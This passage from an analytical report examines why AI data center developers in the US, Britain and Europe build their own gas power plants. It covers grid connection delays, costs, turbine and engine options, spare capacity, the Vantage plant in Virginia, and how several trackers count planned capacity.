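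Operators can also make speculation more expensive. Texas now charges at least $100,000 for a study and requires developers to prove they control the site and make financial commitments toward new lines. The fee is too small to deter the developer of a multibillion-dollar data center, so the financial commitments probably matter more. In New York, some developers have split projects into sites of about 35 MW to avoid the full study that the grid operator requires at 80 MW. In June 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees most interstate power lines, ordered all six regional operators under its authority to justify or reform how they connect large customers, according to ESIG, the industry group that published Thomas and Matevosyan's report.

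### Testing the explanation against the map

Delay alone does not seem to explain the gas plans, because developers would then propose most of the plants where waits are longest, in places such as Northern Virginia and central Ohio. Day and Chediak report that more than a third of the 99 US plants BloombergNEF was tracking in August 2026 were in Texas. They attribute this to the state's plentiful oil and gas and its "historically forgiving regulatory environment".

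Texas would have a large share of the plants in any case, because it has so many data centers. CSIS cites a projection that Texas and Virginia together will have 34% of US data center capacity in 2030. If they split that evenly, Texas would have 17% of the capacity but more than a third of the gas plants. The projection may be too low for Texas, which Cobler says is poised to overtake Virginia as the largest market. Still, Texas would need much more than 17% of the capacity to explain its share of the gas plants.

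Abbott's pause can't explain the concentration either, because it began in August 2026 and BloombergNEF had already counted 114 GW of on-site gas by March. The long Texas queue could explain some of it, since a developer who saw 410 GW of requests ahead might well have expected a long wait, but that developer would have had at least as much reason to worry about delays in Ohio.

However, this test has a serious weakness, because many data centers can be built elsewhere. CSIS points out that sites used to train AI models don't need to be near their users, so their owners look for states where they can get power sooner. A company that gives up on Virginia because of the queue might build in West Texas with its own gas plant. The plant would count toward the Texas total even though the delay in Virginia caused it. The map is good evidence that gas supplies and state rules influence where developers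 build, but much weaker evidence about why they wanted their own power plants.

### What the price and timing suggest

Cost is a better test of that question. Rabobank estimates that on-site gas power costs $100 to $165 per megawatt-hour, compared with $90 to $95 from the grid. For a data center that draws a constant 1 GW, the difference would be about $45 million to $660 million a year. Cheap gas alone wouldn't explain why developers pay that premium, since the grid would still be cheaper. They must be getting something else for the money, and the most obvious benefit is getting power sooner. Rabobank estimates that leaving a cluster of AI chips idle costs $3 billion to $5 billion a year in depreciation and lost revenue.

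People with different interests agree on this. Musfika Mishi, an associate at BloombergNEF, calls speed the biggest motivator for on-site power, according to Newsroom America. Cohen, Sylla and Choudhary (2026), in *The Case for Grid-Connected Data Centers*, want data centers to use the grid instead of private gas plants, but accept that waits of several years give developers "a powerful incentive" to look elsewhere. Their concession is more persuasive than the same claim from a company that sells generators, although they also argue for faster connections and so have some stake in it.

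The timing suggests that connection delays alone don't explain the plans for on-site gas power. Large customers in Northern Virginia were already waiting three to four years before 2024, when very few data centers anywhere built their own gas plants. Developers have announced the vast majority of the current plans since the start of 2025. Waits have grown longer since then, but the cost of waiting has probably risen even faster, as companies compete to launch AI systems and buy chips that lose value quickly. A developer who would tolerate a three-year wait for an ordinary data center might not accept it for one filled with the latest AI hardware.

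### Other reasons to stay off the grid

Cheap gas and easy access to pipelines help determine which sites are practical. They also reduce the premium for on-site power, which could lead a developer to choose it even when the wait for a grid connection is only moderate. This would fit what Bloom Energy's chief executive has said, that the company grows fastest in states with good gas infrastructure and favorable rules.

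A plant behind the meter also needs no approval from the utility or the regional grid operator. This again saves time, but some developers may also want to avoid the conditions attached to a connection. In Texas, a law passed in 2025 allows ERCOT to require large customers on the grid to install equipment that lets it disconnect them in an emergency. Abbott's audit covers the tax breaks, water use and ownership of developers who want a connection, and under its terms projects that fail should be denied one. A fully off-grid data center is less affected by either measure. At Project Jupiter in New Mexico, staying behind the meter also takes the plants outside the state's climate regulation, which suggests that faster connections would not persuade every developer to give up gas.

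Politicians want to protect households from the cost of serving data centers. The price in PJM's capacity auctions rose from $28.92 per megawatt-day for 2024-25 to a capped $333.44 for 2027-28, and utilities pass such costs on to their customers. A bill in Congress, the Ratepayer Protection Act, would direct states to consider a separate cost standard for customers above 100 MW. A developer who supplies a power plant can tell regulators that the neighbors won't have to pay for one. But the developer could also pay for new generation while connected to the grid, and that generation wouldn't have to burn gas or be beside the data center.

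Large power users in Texas have had a more direct financial incentive to generate their own electricity. The state has divided transmission costs among customers by how much grid power they use at four summer peaks, so a large user could cut its share by running its own generators at those times. Frick reports that regulators approved a change to twelve peaks in July 2026, which makes this harder. The old rule may have made on-site plants somewhat more attractive, but the savings came from running them for a few hours, and many of the proposed plants would run most of the year.

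For most of the plants, grid delay looks close to a necessary cause. On-site power usually costs more, and few developers would choose it if the grid could supply them in full by the time their buildings were ready. Some plants are probably exceptions whose main attraction is lighter regulation, but nobody has a reliable count. Delay is not a sufficient cause, because long waits produced few gas plants until AI made time so valuable, and a developer also needs fuel and a state that will allow the plant.

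Faster grid connections may not be enough to displace the gas. Rabobank reports that gas engines and small turbines can be running 12 to 24 months after an order. Cutting a wait in Virginia from seven years to four would be a major achievement for the utility, but a developer could still get power at least two years sooner by burning gas.

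## Connection delays in Britain and continental Europe

Data centers in parts of Europe can wait as long for a grid connection as those in Northern Virginia, but developers have proposed far fewer gas plants in Europe. Only about 16 GW of BloombergNEF's total is outside the US, and EconoTimes does not break that figure down by country. The March 2026 edition of the count listed 115 projects worldwide. Bloomberg Government reports that almost 90% of them were in the US, which leaves little more than a dozen elsewhere.

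### Britain's electricity queue

*Curate* (2026), a consultation on the connection queue by the energy regulator Ofgem, reports that contracted demand tripled in seven months, from 41 GW in November 2024 to 125 GW in June 2025. Contracted demand is the capacity held by customers who have accepted a connection offer but are not yet drawing power. About 73 GW of this is for data centers, in around 315 projects. Almost all the growth was on the high-voltage transmission network, where contracted demand rose from 17 GW to 97 GW. That fits the size of the projects, since the 206 data centers asking for 100 MW or more account for 93% of the data center capacity.

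Developers have built very little of this so far. *Britain's data centre boom is a queue* (Anthony, GridteamAI, 2026) reports that data centers with a working connection have a combined capacity of about 2 GW. The queue is about 36 times as large. Existing sites also use much less power than their connections allow. The National Energy System Operator (NESO), which plans and balances Britain's grid, expects data centers to use 5.4 TWh in 2026, an average draw of about 0.6 GW. *Inside the reality of Britain's data centre boom* (Alexander, 2026) also found that much of today's capacity is unused. Some of the gap is normal, because operators fill their buildings gradually and keep capacity in reserve.

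Ofgem estimates that building every data center in the queue would cost £693 billion, or about 23% of the UK's annual economic output. By comparison, the four largest American technology companies were expected to spend about $650 billion on AI infrastructure worldwide in 2026. Even spread over a decade, building the whole queue would be an unusually large investment for one industry in a country of Britain's size.

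The queue is inflated for much the same reasons as US queues. A site becomes far more valuable once it has planning permission and a grid connection, and holding a place in the queue has cost very little. Ofgem describes "powered land" developers, who assemble the land, the permission and the connection and then sell the package. Such a firm may need to sell only one or two of its sites to make a good return on all of them. Developers also switched at least 9 GW of planned connections on the transmission network from batteries to data centers between May 2024 and August 2025.

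Estimates of how much of the queue is serious vary widely. Greenberg Traurig's *The new race for power*, a law firm's briefing, cites a NESO survey that identified 71 data centers, totaling about 20 GW of demand, with a financial commitment and a final investment decision. The survey was voluntary, and developers had an incentive to describe their projects as advanced. At Ofgem's average cost of £9.5 million per megawatt, those 71 sites would cost about £190 billion. NESO forecasts a much lower 8.7 GW connected by 2036 and says the pipeline probably overstates peak demand from data centers by a wide margin.

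Ofgem's figures, updated on 7 December 2026, showed 373 data center projects in the queue, totaling 75.8 GW, Campbell reports. The number of projects had risen by almost a fifth since the July consultation, but their capacity by only 4%. Other sources give different totals, including "at least 80GW" in a report by the law firm Pinsent Masons and the 100 GW that an Ofgem director mentioned to City AM in May. The totals probably differ in date and in which projects they include.

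In the December update, 8.2 GW is due to connect by 2030, so nearly nine-tenths of the queue has a later date. Some of the later dates may suit the developers, since a site without planning permission or a customer could not use a connection sooner. Even the 8.2 GW looks optimistic, because adding it to the 2 GW already connected would give Britain more data center capacity in 2030 than NESO expects in 2036.

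### How long British projects wait

*Ofgem outlines next steps for demand connections reforms*, by the technology trade body techUK, says that data center projects wait up to eight years. Like Dominion's seven years in Virginia, this is a maximum, and it comes from a group whose members want faster connections. Ofgem indirectly supports the figure. It says that earlier reforms brought forward about 7.8 GW of projects by an average of six years, so those projects must previously have had connection dates at least six years away on average.

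The UK government's consultation document *Accelerating electricity network connections for strategic demand* attributes connection delays to both the time it takes to build new network equipment and a connection process overwhelmed by applications. Removing speculative projects would ease the backlog of applications, but a serious project would still have to wait for its substation to be built.

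Delays have already affected well-funded developers. In July 2026 the British cloud company Nscale said the grid connection for its new AI campus would not be ready for the planned 2027 opening, according to the business publication MEED. OpenAI paused a multibillion-pound data center project in Britain in April, citing regulation and high energy costs. The Guardian then reported that there was also uncertainty about the site's grid connection.

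Britain's high electricity prices complicate the argument that slow connections drive developers to gas. In the US, on-site gas usually costs more than grid power, which suggests that its buyers are paying to avoid a wait. Grid power is much more expensive in Britain, so developers there may also choose gas to save money. Very large business users in the UK paid 21.76 pence per kilowatt-hour (about £218 per megawatt-hour), including taxes, in the second half of 2025. Anthony at GridteamAI points out that this was the highest price among 14 countries and more than twice the median.

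Gas also costs more in Britain than in Texas, so American estimates for on-site power don't apply there. But a private plant can avoid some of the network charges and levies that raise British bills. If a plant can produce power for less than £218 per megawatt-hour, a developer might want one even without a queue for grid connections. British interest in gas is therefore weaker evidence of connection delays than it would be where grid power is cheap.

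### The gas network as a faster route

Ofgem provides more direct evidence. Anthony at GridteamAI reports that in June 2026 the regulator recorded a rise in applications to join the gas network, "principally driven by data centres aiming to achieve earlier operation". Ofgem's explanation deserves more weight than a supplier's because the regulator doesn't sell gas or generators and sees information from all the gas networks.

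Ofgem's data suggested about 117 active gas connection cases, ranging from initial enquiries to formal applications. Many will go no further, because an enquiry commits a developer to very little. In April, Future Energy Networks, the gas networks' trade body, counted only seven applications that had secured a connection.

Some of these sites would use gas only for backup. But Silvia Simon, the trade body's head of research, told City AM that data center developers want gas connections "not just for resilience, but for primary supply," meaning that some plan to run on gas every day.

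Future Energy Networks, a trade body with an interest in making gas look quick, says a new gas connection typically takes six months to two years. A very large site could take longer if the local pipes need strengthening. While waiting for the connection, a developer can order gas engines, which Rabobank estimates take 12 to 24 months. A site could therefore have its own power in about two years if planning and environmental permits don't delay it, compared with up to eight years for the grid. Even if the gas connection took four years, twice the upper estimate, it would be ready years before the slowest grid connections.

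The 15.4 TWh of gas for the seven secured connections averages 2.2 TWh per site, enough for each to generate a steady 100 to 125 MW at 40 to 50% efficiency. That is far more than a site would use for occasional backup. But if the trade body based the total on each connection's maximum capacity rather than the sites' expected use, some of the seven could still be backup supplies.

The same arithmetic suggests that BloombergNEF's count misses most of the British enquiries. If all 117 cases were as large as the average secured connection, they could supply 12 to 15 GW of steady power, nearly all of the 16 GW that BloombergNEF counts outside the US. Many of the cases are probably smaller, but a simpler explanation is also that an enquiry to a gas network usually does not appear in the public documents BloombergNEF uses.

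### What seven connections would do to the 2030 target

The British government's Clean Power 2030 target requires clean sources to produce at least 95% of Great Britain's electricity in a year of typical weather. The share from unabated gas, meaning gas burned without capturing the carbon dioxide, must stay below 5%. In New Dispatch, one of two ways of reaching the target that NESO modeled, unabated gas produces 18.1 TWh in 2030, mostly at power stations that run when there is too little wind and sun.

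At the same efficiencies, the gas for the seven connections would generate 6.2 to 7.7 TWh of electricity, equal to 34% to 43% of the gas power in the New Dispatch pathway for all of Great Britain.

This calculation, which Anthony at GridteamAI published, assumes that the 15.4 TWh is a year's supply. The trade body did not say so outright, but it compared the total to heating 1.3 million homes. That is about 11,800 kilowatt-hours per home, close to what a typical British household burns in a year. The calculation also assumes that developers build all seven sites by 2030, use all the gas and burn it only to make electricity. If the sites used half the gas, the share would be half as large. The efficiency range is reasonable for engines and small turbines.

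NESO's pathway may already include these data centers, in which case they would use up a large part of the gas power it allows. A site that never connects to the grid may not be in the pathway, and its gas power would then come on top of the 18.1 TWh. For 18.1 TWh to be less than 5% of generation, the total must be more than 362 TWh. Adding 7.7 TWh from the seven sites could then raise the share of gas to almost 7%, which could be enough to miss the target if official statistics count the sites' output.

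### Which gas plants count

A plant can count toward the target without supplying the grid. The energy department's methodology, published in September 2025, defines Great Britain's generation to include "power plants, non-CHP autogeneration, and microgeneration". Autogeneration is electricity that a business makes for its own use, so an ordinary gas engine at an off-grid data center counts.

Combined heat and power (CHP) plants generate electricity and also use the waste heat, for example to dry paper at a mill. The government leaves most gas-fired CHP plants out of the calculation because, according to its technical annex, they don't exist mainly to make electricity and their emissions already count in industry's share of the national carbon budget. An excluded plant's output is left out of both the gas total and total generation.

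A data center needs little heat but a lot of cooling. Absorption chillers can use an engine's hot exhaust to chill water, and a site near a town could sell its heat to local homes. If either arrangement qualified the plant as combined heat and power, its electricity could be excluded from the target. The plant would still exist mainly to make electricity, so the government's reason for the exclusion would not really apply. The annex dates from December 2024, when few people expected data centers to build power plants in Britain, and it doesn't mention them.

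Ownership may also matter, because the exclusion doesn't cover "major power producers", a statistical category for companies whose main business is generating electricity. The output of a combined heat and power plant beside a data center could therefore count toward the target if such a company owned the plant, but could be left out if the data center owned it.

This would make the clean power target a less reliable measure of how much gas Britain burns for electricity, though the plants would still emit the same amount of carbon dioxide and count toward the national carbon budget. Julian Leslie, NESO's director of strategic planning, told City AM that data centers running on unabated gas raise "an interesting question" about the country's clean power goals. Future plants could make that question more pressing, since the calculation above used only seven of the roughly 117 cases.

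### Frankfurt, Amsterdam and Dublin

On the continent and in Ireland, the longest delays are in the established data center hubs. Developers in Frankfurt, London, Amsterdam, Paris and Dublin can wait seven to ten years, according to the think tank Interface, which MEED cites. MEED adds that the Netherlands and Frankfurt have "effectively banned" new connections until at least 2030 because their grids are congested. Developers willing to build outside these hubs may get power much sooner.

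Germany is trying to double its data center capacity by 2030, according to Rabobank's *The great electrification*, although its main hub may not be able to connect new sites before then. BloombergNEF finds that some countries have begun to choose between applicants where grid capacity is scarce. German grid operators favor the most advanced projects, while Spain ranks projects by sustainability.

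Ireland is the clearest European example of connection delays leading to gas. Operators there had relied on grid power and turned to gas turbines after the temporary halt to new connections around Dublin, so it is hard to attribute the change to cheap gas or lax regulation.

New Irish rules could lead developers to keep building gas plants even if grid connections get faster. Large data centers must now bring new generation onto the system, and BloombergNEF expects this to encourage investment in gas, although developers must also match 80% of their annual demand with additional renewable energy. A developer in Ireland may therefore build a gas plant to be allowed onto the grid, rather than because the grid isn't ready, as may happen in Texas. MEED reports that Ireland is spending €18.9 billion on its grid between 2026 and 2030. This should shorten the waits but would not by itself remove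 the requirement to add generation.

### How much gas Europe is planning

There is little evidence of on-site gas plans elsewhere in Europe. In December 2026, the journalism group Investigate Europe and its partners released a database of about 2,900 active and planned data centers in 32 countries. Schmidt and Joyner (2026) report in *Europe's data centre plans could hike electricity use tenfold, erasing renewable gains* that completing most of the roughly 800 planned sites could increase the industry's electricity use tenfold and its greenhouse gas emissions about eightfold.

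These headline estimates cover electricity, water and emissions, but not how many sites would burn their own gas. If electricity use grows tenfold and emissions only eightfold, emissions per unit of electricity must fall by about a fifth. That would be surprising if many of the new sites ran on gas, which emits more per unit than most of Europe's grids, so the investigators seem to have assumed that the grid would supply most of the planned data centers. If many developers chose gas instead, emissions could be higher than the investigation projects.

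Secrecy is one reason so little is known. The European Commission collects data on individual sites from operators, but Schmidt and Joyner report that Microsoft, Amazon and others successfully lobbied it to keep the data confidential. Lighthouse Reports' *Data Centre Silence* (2026) describes a legal challenge seeking disclosure of the data.

Secrecy probably doesn't explain the whole difference from the US. Large gas plants in the European Union need environmental permits, and the public can normally comment before the authorities grant them, so a developer could hardly hide a 500 MW power station, even if it can keep a data center's electricity use confidential. If Europe had a wave of advanced gas projects on the American scale, BloombergNEF would probably have found more than 16 GW outside the US. Smaller plants and early plans would be much easier to miss, as the British enquiries show.

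Even if all 16 GW were in Europe, they would meet only part of the demand forecast there. At a capacity factor of 60%, the plants would generate about 84 TWh a year. According to Euronews' *Could Europe's AI boom drive up your energy bills?* (2026), the data center boom could add as much demand as Spain, which uses about 250 TWh a year. The grid or another source would have to supply about two-thirds of that, or developers would have to build fewer data centers.

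Europe therefore adds to the evidence from the US that delays alone don't lead to many gas plants. Frankfurt and the Netherlands have some of the tightest restrictions anywhere, yet the plans there are much harder to document than those in Texas. Some developers have probably moved to less crowded parts of Europe, just as American ones have left Virginia for other states. Those who stay face higher gas prices than in the US, and the emissions trading systems in the EU and the UK make operators of all but the smallest gas plants pay for the carbon dioxide they emit. In Ireland and Britain, where the evidence of interest in gas is strongest, developers at least have gas network operators willing to connect them.

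## Why developers choose gas

On-site gas power usually costs more than grid power, but electricity is a small expense compared with what an AI data center can earn. In *Bypassing the Grid*, Cleanview founder Michael Thomas estimates that revenue at $10 million to $12 million a year per megawatt. At that rate, a developer can pay well over the usual price for electricity and still make more money by opening early.

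### What earlier power is worth

A data center that draws 100 MW all year uses 876,000 megawatt-hours (MWh) of electricity. If on-site gas costs $50 per MWh more than the grid, the extra cost is about $44 million a year. By Thomas's estimate, the data center would take in $1.0 billion to $1.2 billion a year, so the extra cost is about 4% of revenue. Rabobank's cost estimates imply a gap of $5 to $75 per MWh, so $50 is towards the high end.

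A developer who got gas power three years before a grid connection would pay about $131 million extra over that time and take in at least $3 billion. In *Assessing Data Center Power Options with the Transition Acceleration Framework*, a paper from the research firm Rhodium Group, McClintock, Mohan and colleagues (2026) call getting power quickly "non-negotiable" for much the same reason. Every month of delay defers the return on the chips, which are worth far more than the equipment that powers them.

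Much of that revenue has to cover the chips, which are the largest cost. Suppose the chips for a 100 MW data center cost $3 billion and are worth nothing after five years. They lose $600 million in value each year, which leaves $400 million to $600 million for the building, staff, electricity and the owner's profit. The $44 million premium would be 7 to 11% of that, which is affordable only while the price of AI computing stays high. If competition halved the revenue, the chips' loss of value would absorb all of it. Nobody would then build a new site, though owners would still want to run the chips they already had, because idle chips lose value about as fast as busy ones.

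A developer who waits for grid power loses the profit from the years of delay and any customers who go to a competitor, but not all of the revenue. If the developer knows that grid power will arrive in 2031, it can put off buying chips and install better ones then. A company that already has chips in a warehouse loses much more by waiting.

The revenue also goes to whoever runs the chips. Many developers are landlords who receive only a fraction of it as rent, so expensive power makes sense for them only if a tenant will pay for an early opening. Even after all these deductions, the premium for on-site gas power is small enough that opening a year or two sooner would usually justify it.

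### The machines

Developers can burn gas in several kinds of machine, and BloombergNEF describes the choice as a trade-off between speed, cost, efficiency and emissions. Thomas reports that the large turbines needed for combined-cycle plants are "largely unavailable". These plants get the most electricity from their fuel and would otherwise be the obvious choice for running day and night.

GE Vernova, one of the three leading turbine makers, had a gas turbine backlog of 116 GW in July 2026 and was taking reservations for delivery in 2031, according to *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* (Martucci, 2026). GE Vernova (2025) reported 62 GW of orders and reservations at the end of September 2025. Demand has remained strong since July. The financial site FinanzNachrichten reports in *GE Vernova* (2026) that third-quarter orders rose 96% to $29.3 billion, although that total includes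 other products, such as grid equipment.

Other sources report similar waits. *The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter's summary of International Energy Agency (IEA) findings, gives a lead time of five years for gas turbines. Manufacturers were quoting lead times as long as five to seven years when Cleanview's *Bypassing the Grid* first appeared in February 2026. Data centers have contributed to the shortage, though utilities are buying turbines too. Orders for turbines to power data centers rose 70% in 2025, according to Eco-Business' *AI's energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions*.

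A developer who orders a large turbine today will get it at about the time AEP Ohio expects to have grid power for its new data centers. Gas is faster only for developers who reserved a large turbine years ago or can make do with smaller machines.

The table compares the main options. The sizes and efficiencies are typical values, and the waits are approximate.

| Equipment | Size of one unit | Share of fuel energy turned into electricity | Wait for delivery | Main drawback |
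|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined-cycle plant | 300 MW or more | Up to 60% | 5 years or more | Slow to build, expensive to back up |
| Large single-cycle turbine | 50–400 MW | 35–40% | About 5 years | High fuel use |
| Aircraft-derived turbine | 30–60 MW | About 40% | 1–2 years | High fuel use |
| Piston engine | 2–20 MW | 40–50% | 1–2 years | Many machines to maintain, more local pollution |
| Truck-mounted turbine or engine | 2–35 MW | 30–40% | Under a year, if units are free | Noise, high fuel use |
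| Fuel cell | Under 1 MW | 50–60% | Months, according to Bloom Energy | High price, cells wear out |

Aeroderivative turbines are jet engines adapted to turn a generator, and they are light and start within minutes. Some developers plan to reuse engines that once powered Boeing 747s, and others are buying refurbished turbines from industrial sites. Piston engines work like those in ships and trucks, and one company that normally sells engines for cruise ships has agreed to power a data center. Truck-mounted units arrive on trailers with much of the assembly done, which saves months of construction. They also suit developers who need power for only a few years, because the owner can then drive them to another site.

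Fuel cells avoid much of the efficiency penalty of small machines, and developers can add modules as a site grows. Bloom Energy promised Oracle in 2025 that it could power an entire data center within 90 days. Thomas puts Bloom's share of the on-site equipment Cleanview tracks at 14% and attributes its recent growth to Oracle's order for Project Jupiter. That New Mexico campus was originally going to use single-cycle turbines, but its developers have apparently dropped most or all of them. Caterpillar has the largest share, 33%, with more than 8.8 GW of engines and small turbines that already have permits.

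The smaller machines generally use more fuel, but the extra fuel costs little compared with a delay. A small single-cycle turbine at 35% efficiency burns about 9.8 million British thermal units (MMBtu) of gas for each MWh, and a combined-cycle plant at 60% burns about 5.7. If gas costs $4 per MMBtu, the extra fuel costs about $16 per MWh, or $14 million a year for a 100 MW data center, which is about five days of the data center's revenue.

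Martos reports in *U.S. gas power proposals tied to data centers nearly double* that developers are switching to small machines. If enough of them switch, the makers of those machines will probably have long backlogs as well.

### Spare machines

A data center without a grid connection has no outside supply to draw on when a generator is out of service, so it needs more generating capacity than it uses. For example, a site that draws 100 MW can run on five 20 MW turbines when all of them work. If each turbine is out of service 5% of the time for repairs or maintenance, and the outages are independent, a site with only five turbines will be short of power for about 1,980 hours a year.

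| Turbines installed | Total capacity | Hours a year with less than 100 MW available |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 MW | 1,982 |
| 6 | 120 MW | 287 |
| 7 | 140 MW | 33 |
| 8 | 160 MW | 3 |

Data centers often promise their customers less than an hour of downtime a year, so even eight turbines would need some backup from batteries or diesel generators. Real plants can be more reliable than the table shows, because operators schedule maintenance so that two turbines are not out at once. They can also be less reliable, because a gas supply failure stops every turbine.

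Smaller machines arrive sooner, and they also reduce the spare capacity a site needs. At a 100 MW site, two spare 50 MW turbines would double capacity to 200 MW, whereas two spare 5 MW engines would add only 10%. A site with many small engines needs more than two spares, because more engines will be out of service at any time, but its total spare capacity is still likely to be lower.

If the typical site had 160 MW of generators for each 100 MW of demand, BloombergNEF's 181 GW would supply only about 113 GW of data centers, and the rest would be spare capacity. The generators at such a site would have a capacity factor of about 63%, since the site would use only 100 MW of the 160 MW they could produce. Sites that also have a grid connection can operate with fewer spare generators.

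Another problem is that an AI data center's power demand can change very quickly, because thousands of chips training a model can start or finish a step at the same moment. New Power's *Data centres need batteries, UPS and capacitors to stop load swings* describes an IEA example in which one block of a data center went from 6 MW to 30 MW in a quarter of a second, much faster than a gas turbine or diesel generator can respond. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* identifies these swings as one of the main challenges for on-site gas. On the public grid, many other generators and customers help absorb the swings, although large ones can cause trouble there too.

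Batteries can supply the shortfall while the generators catch up. By April 2026, BloombergNEF had tracked announcements of 4.9 GW of batteries at data centers with on-site fossil fuel plants, according to Energy Connects' *Data Centers Are Finding a Surprising Way to Deploy Batteries*. That was about a third of the on-site battery capacity announced for data centers worldwide. Caterpillar and GE Vernova now offer batteries with gas generators, either directly or through partners.

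### What a private plant costs

Martos estimates that all 378 GW of gas plants in development in the US would cost more than $647 billion to build, or about $1,700 per kilowatt. That average includes utilities' large plants, so it is only a rough guide to what developers pay for small machines they need quickly. Grid power has no equivalent price per kilowatt. Customers pay mainly for the electricity they use and may also contribute to a substation and new lines, the cost of which varies widely by site.

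At $1,700 per kilowatt, the 160 MW plant in the example above would cost $272 million, or about three months of the data center's revenue. Before interest, that comes to about $16 per MWh if the plant runs for 20 years, $62 if it runs for five, and $104 if it runs for three. The five- and three-year figures would be lower if the owner could sell the machines afterwards.

Fuel adds about $39 per MWh for a small single-cycle turbine, again assuming gas at $4 per MMBtu. A plant that has to pay for itself in five years would therefore produce power at about $101 per MWh before interest and maintenance. That is close to the bottom of Rabobank's range for on-site gas, $100 to $165, and somewhat above its estimate of $90 to $95 for the grid. A plant that runs for 20 years could be cheaper than the grid, so much of the premium for on-site gas comes from recovering the plant's cost over a short time.

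*The IEA Weighs in* reports the IEA's view that on-site power requires overbuilding, raises overall costs, makes reliability harder to achieve and risks fuel bottlenecks. A developer can accept all of these drawbacks and still prefer to open three years sooner.

### Vantage's plant in Virginia

Vantage Data Centers has run a data center in Sterling, in Northern Virginia's Loudoun County, entirely on its own gas plant since September 2025. All Virginia News' *Loudoun supervisors approve Dominion Golden Substation 6-3* (2026) says the company turned to gas after learning that Dominion could not supply it until 2040. That implies a much longer wait than the seven-year maximum Dominion gave in 2024.

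Vantage trucked in eight gas turbines made by Solar Turbines, a Caterpillar subsidiary. The air permit from Virginia DEQ (2023), the state's environmental regulator, lists each one at 16.5 MW, for a total of 132 MW. Each single-cycle turbine burns 161 MMBtu of gas an hour at full output, an efficiency of about 35%. An underground pipeline runs past the site, so Vantage didn't have to wait for a new one.

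Vantage Data Centers' page for the site, *Ashburn (VA2) Data Center Campus*, lists a capacity of 96 MW for the computers alone. The turbines' capacity is more than a third higher, but some of it must power cooling and other equipment. If these add a fifth, the site needs about 115 MW at full load, almost exactly the output of seven turbines, which leaves one spare. At the same 5% outage rate as before, the turbines would fall short for about 500 hours a year.

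Diesel generators cover the rest. The permit allows 49 emergency units totaling about 135 MW, enough to run the whole site if every turbine stopped. It also allows two more to restart the turbines after a complete shutdown. In all, Vantage has permission for about 272 MW of generators to serve a load of around 115 MW. Only the 132 MW of turbines would appear in a count of gas plants. The permit limits the diesel generators mostly to emergencies and testing, so they can't routinely replace the turbines.

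The project also shows that even a fast option can take years. Cleanview's *Vantage VA2* dates the permit application to May 2022, but the permit itself lists a second application from March 2023. The turbines were probably part of the second application, because an earlier permit, which the state issued in April 2023, covered nine diesel generators. The state approved the turbines in September 2023, and construction of the data center finished two years later. Vantage therefore needed about two and a half years from applying for the turbines to running on them, though much of that time went into buildings it would have had to put up anyway.

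Vantage has always described the turbines as temporary. Mark Freeman, its vice president of global marketing, said they would be used only until the grid has enough capacity, according to the D.C. Bar's *Data Center Boom*. Residents, some of whom live within a few hundred feet, complain of constant noise and fumes. Cork and Dominici (2026), in *Air Quality, Health, and Economic Impacts of the Vantage Data Center Facility*, estimate that the plant would cause $53 million to $99 million in health damages a year if it emitted as much as its permit allows.

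In November 2026 Dominion agreed to connect the campus in about two years, after which Vantage is supposed to dismantle the turbines. After Dominion made this offer, county supervisors approved a new substation for the utility by six votes to three. If both companies keep to the deal, the turbines will have run for a little over three years. Dominion brought the 2040 connection date forward by 12 years when it needed the county's approval, so that date evidently depended on the utility's priorities as well as on how fast it could build. Few other developers will have neighbors and a pending vote to help them move up the queue.

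Vantage seems to regard gas as more than a one-off. In February 2025, it announced a partnership to install more than 1 GW of on-site power across its North American data centers. It has since reserved another 400 MW for 2027 from a different supplier, Liberty Power Innovations.

### Why so little wind and solar

Axios' *The AI boom is making natural gas great again* (2026) reports that nearly 75% of the planned on-site power equipment Cleanview found in permits, site plans and equipment deals runs on gas. Many developers mention renewables when they announce a project, but Cleanview found virtually none who planned to build them in the short term. Permits may overstate gas's share somewhat, since a gas turbine needs an air permit and a solar panel doesn't, but Cleanview also looked at equipment orders.

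BloombergNEF objects to on-site renewables because they use a lot of land and operators lack control over their output. Both problems matter a great deal to a data center, which has a large and nearly constant demand for power on a small site.

Vantage's campus covers 18 acres. A solar farm that generated as much electricity over a year as a 100 MW data center uses would cover about 2,400 acres, or nearly four square miles, because solar farms typically need about six acres per megawatt and produce about a quarter of their maximum output on average. Vantage paid $46 million for its land, or about $2.6 million an acre, and at that price the land for the solar farm would cost over $6 billion. So a developer would build the farm on cheaper land elsewhere, but would then need power lines to bring the electricity to the data center, and a shortage of lines is why the developer wanted on-site power.

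Land is a weaker objection to solar and wind in West Texas, where it is cheap and a data center can sit beside its own solar and wind farms. Many of the proposed gas plants are in Texas, so land can't be the only reason developers choose gas. At any site, developers can't control when solar and wind farms produce power. A solar farm that generates as much electricity in a year as a data center uses will produce far too much at noon in June and nothing at night. Batteries can supply a site overnight, but several overcast days in a row would drain them unless the developer installed many more. A gas generator keeps running in any weather as long as fuel arrives.

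Nuclear and geothermal plants would solve both problems, but McClintock and colleagues describe them as still early and costly. Allsup (2026) reports in *Building clean power for data centers in a gas-obsessed market* that renewable energy developers say their prospects are starting to recover, though slowly.

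## How much of the planned capacity will be built

Developers have proposed 165 GW of on-site gas power in the United States, but only about 4 GW was running by October 2026. Most of the proposals are less than two years old, so few have had time to succeed or fail.

### Three counts

Counts of the plants' capacity differ widely. For the US in the summer of 2026, Global Energy Monitor counted 189 GW, BloombergNEF 126 GW and Cleanview 97 GW.

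In the table below, the BloombergNEF figures come from Bloomberg Government, Day and Chediak, and EconoTimes. The Global Energy Monitor figures come from Martos. The Cleanview figures come from Thomas, from Gulf News' *AI data centers drive off-grid gas boom, rivaling Mexico's power capacity*, and from Thomas's *Data Center Developers Have Announced More Than 100 GW of Their Own* (2026).

| Tracker | Date | Area | What it counts | Total | Status |
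|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BloombergNEF | March 2026 | World | On-site gas at data centers | 114 GW planned | Another 2 GW operating; about 7.5 GW of the plans under construction |
| BloombergNEF | August 2026 | US | Same | 126 GW planned | 99 proposed plants |
| BloombergNEF | November 2026 | World | Same | 181 GW planned, 165 GW of it in the US | All stages |
| Global Energy Monitor | End of 2025 | US | Gas plants of 50 MW or more built mainly for data centers | 95–100 GW planned | All stages before operation |
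| Global Energy Monitor | Mid-2026 | US | Same | 189 GW planned | 16.9 GW under construction |
| Cleanview | February 2026 | US | Behind-the-meter power at data centers | 56 GW | 46 data centers |
| Cleanview | June 2026 | US | Same | About 90 GW | 2.0 GW operating, 1.1 GW under construction, 32.5 GW permitted |
| Cleanview | August 2026 | US | Same | 97 GW | About 2 GW operating |
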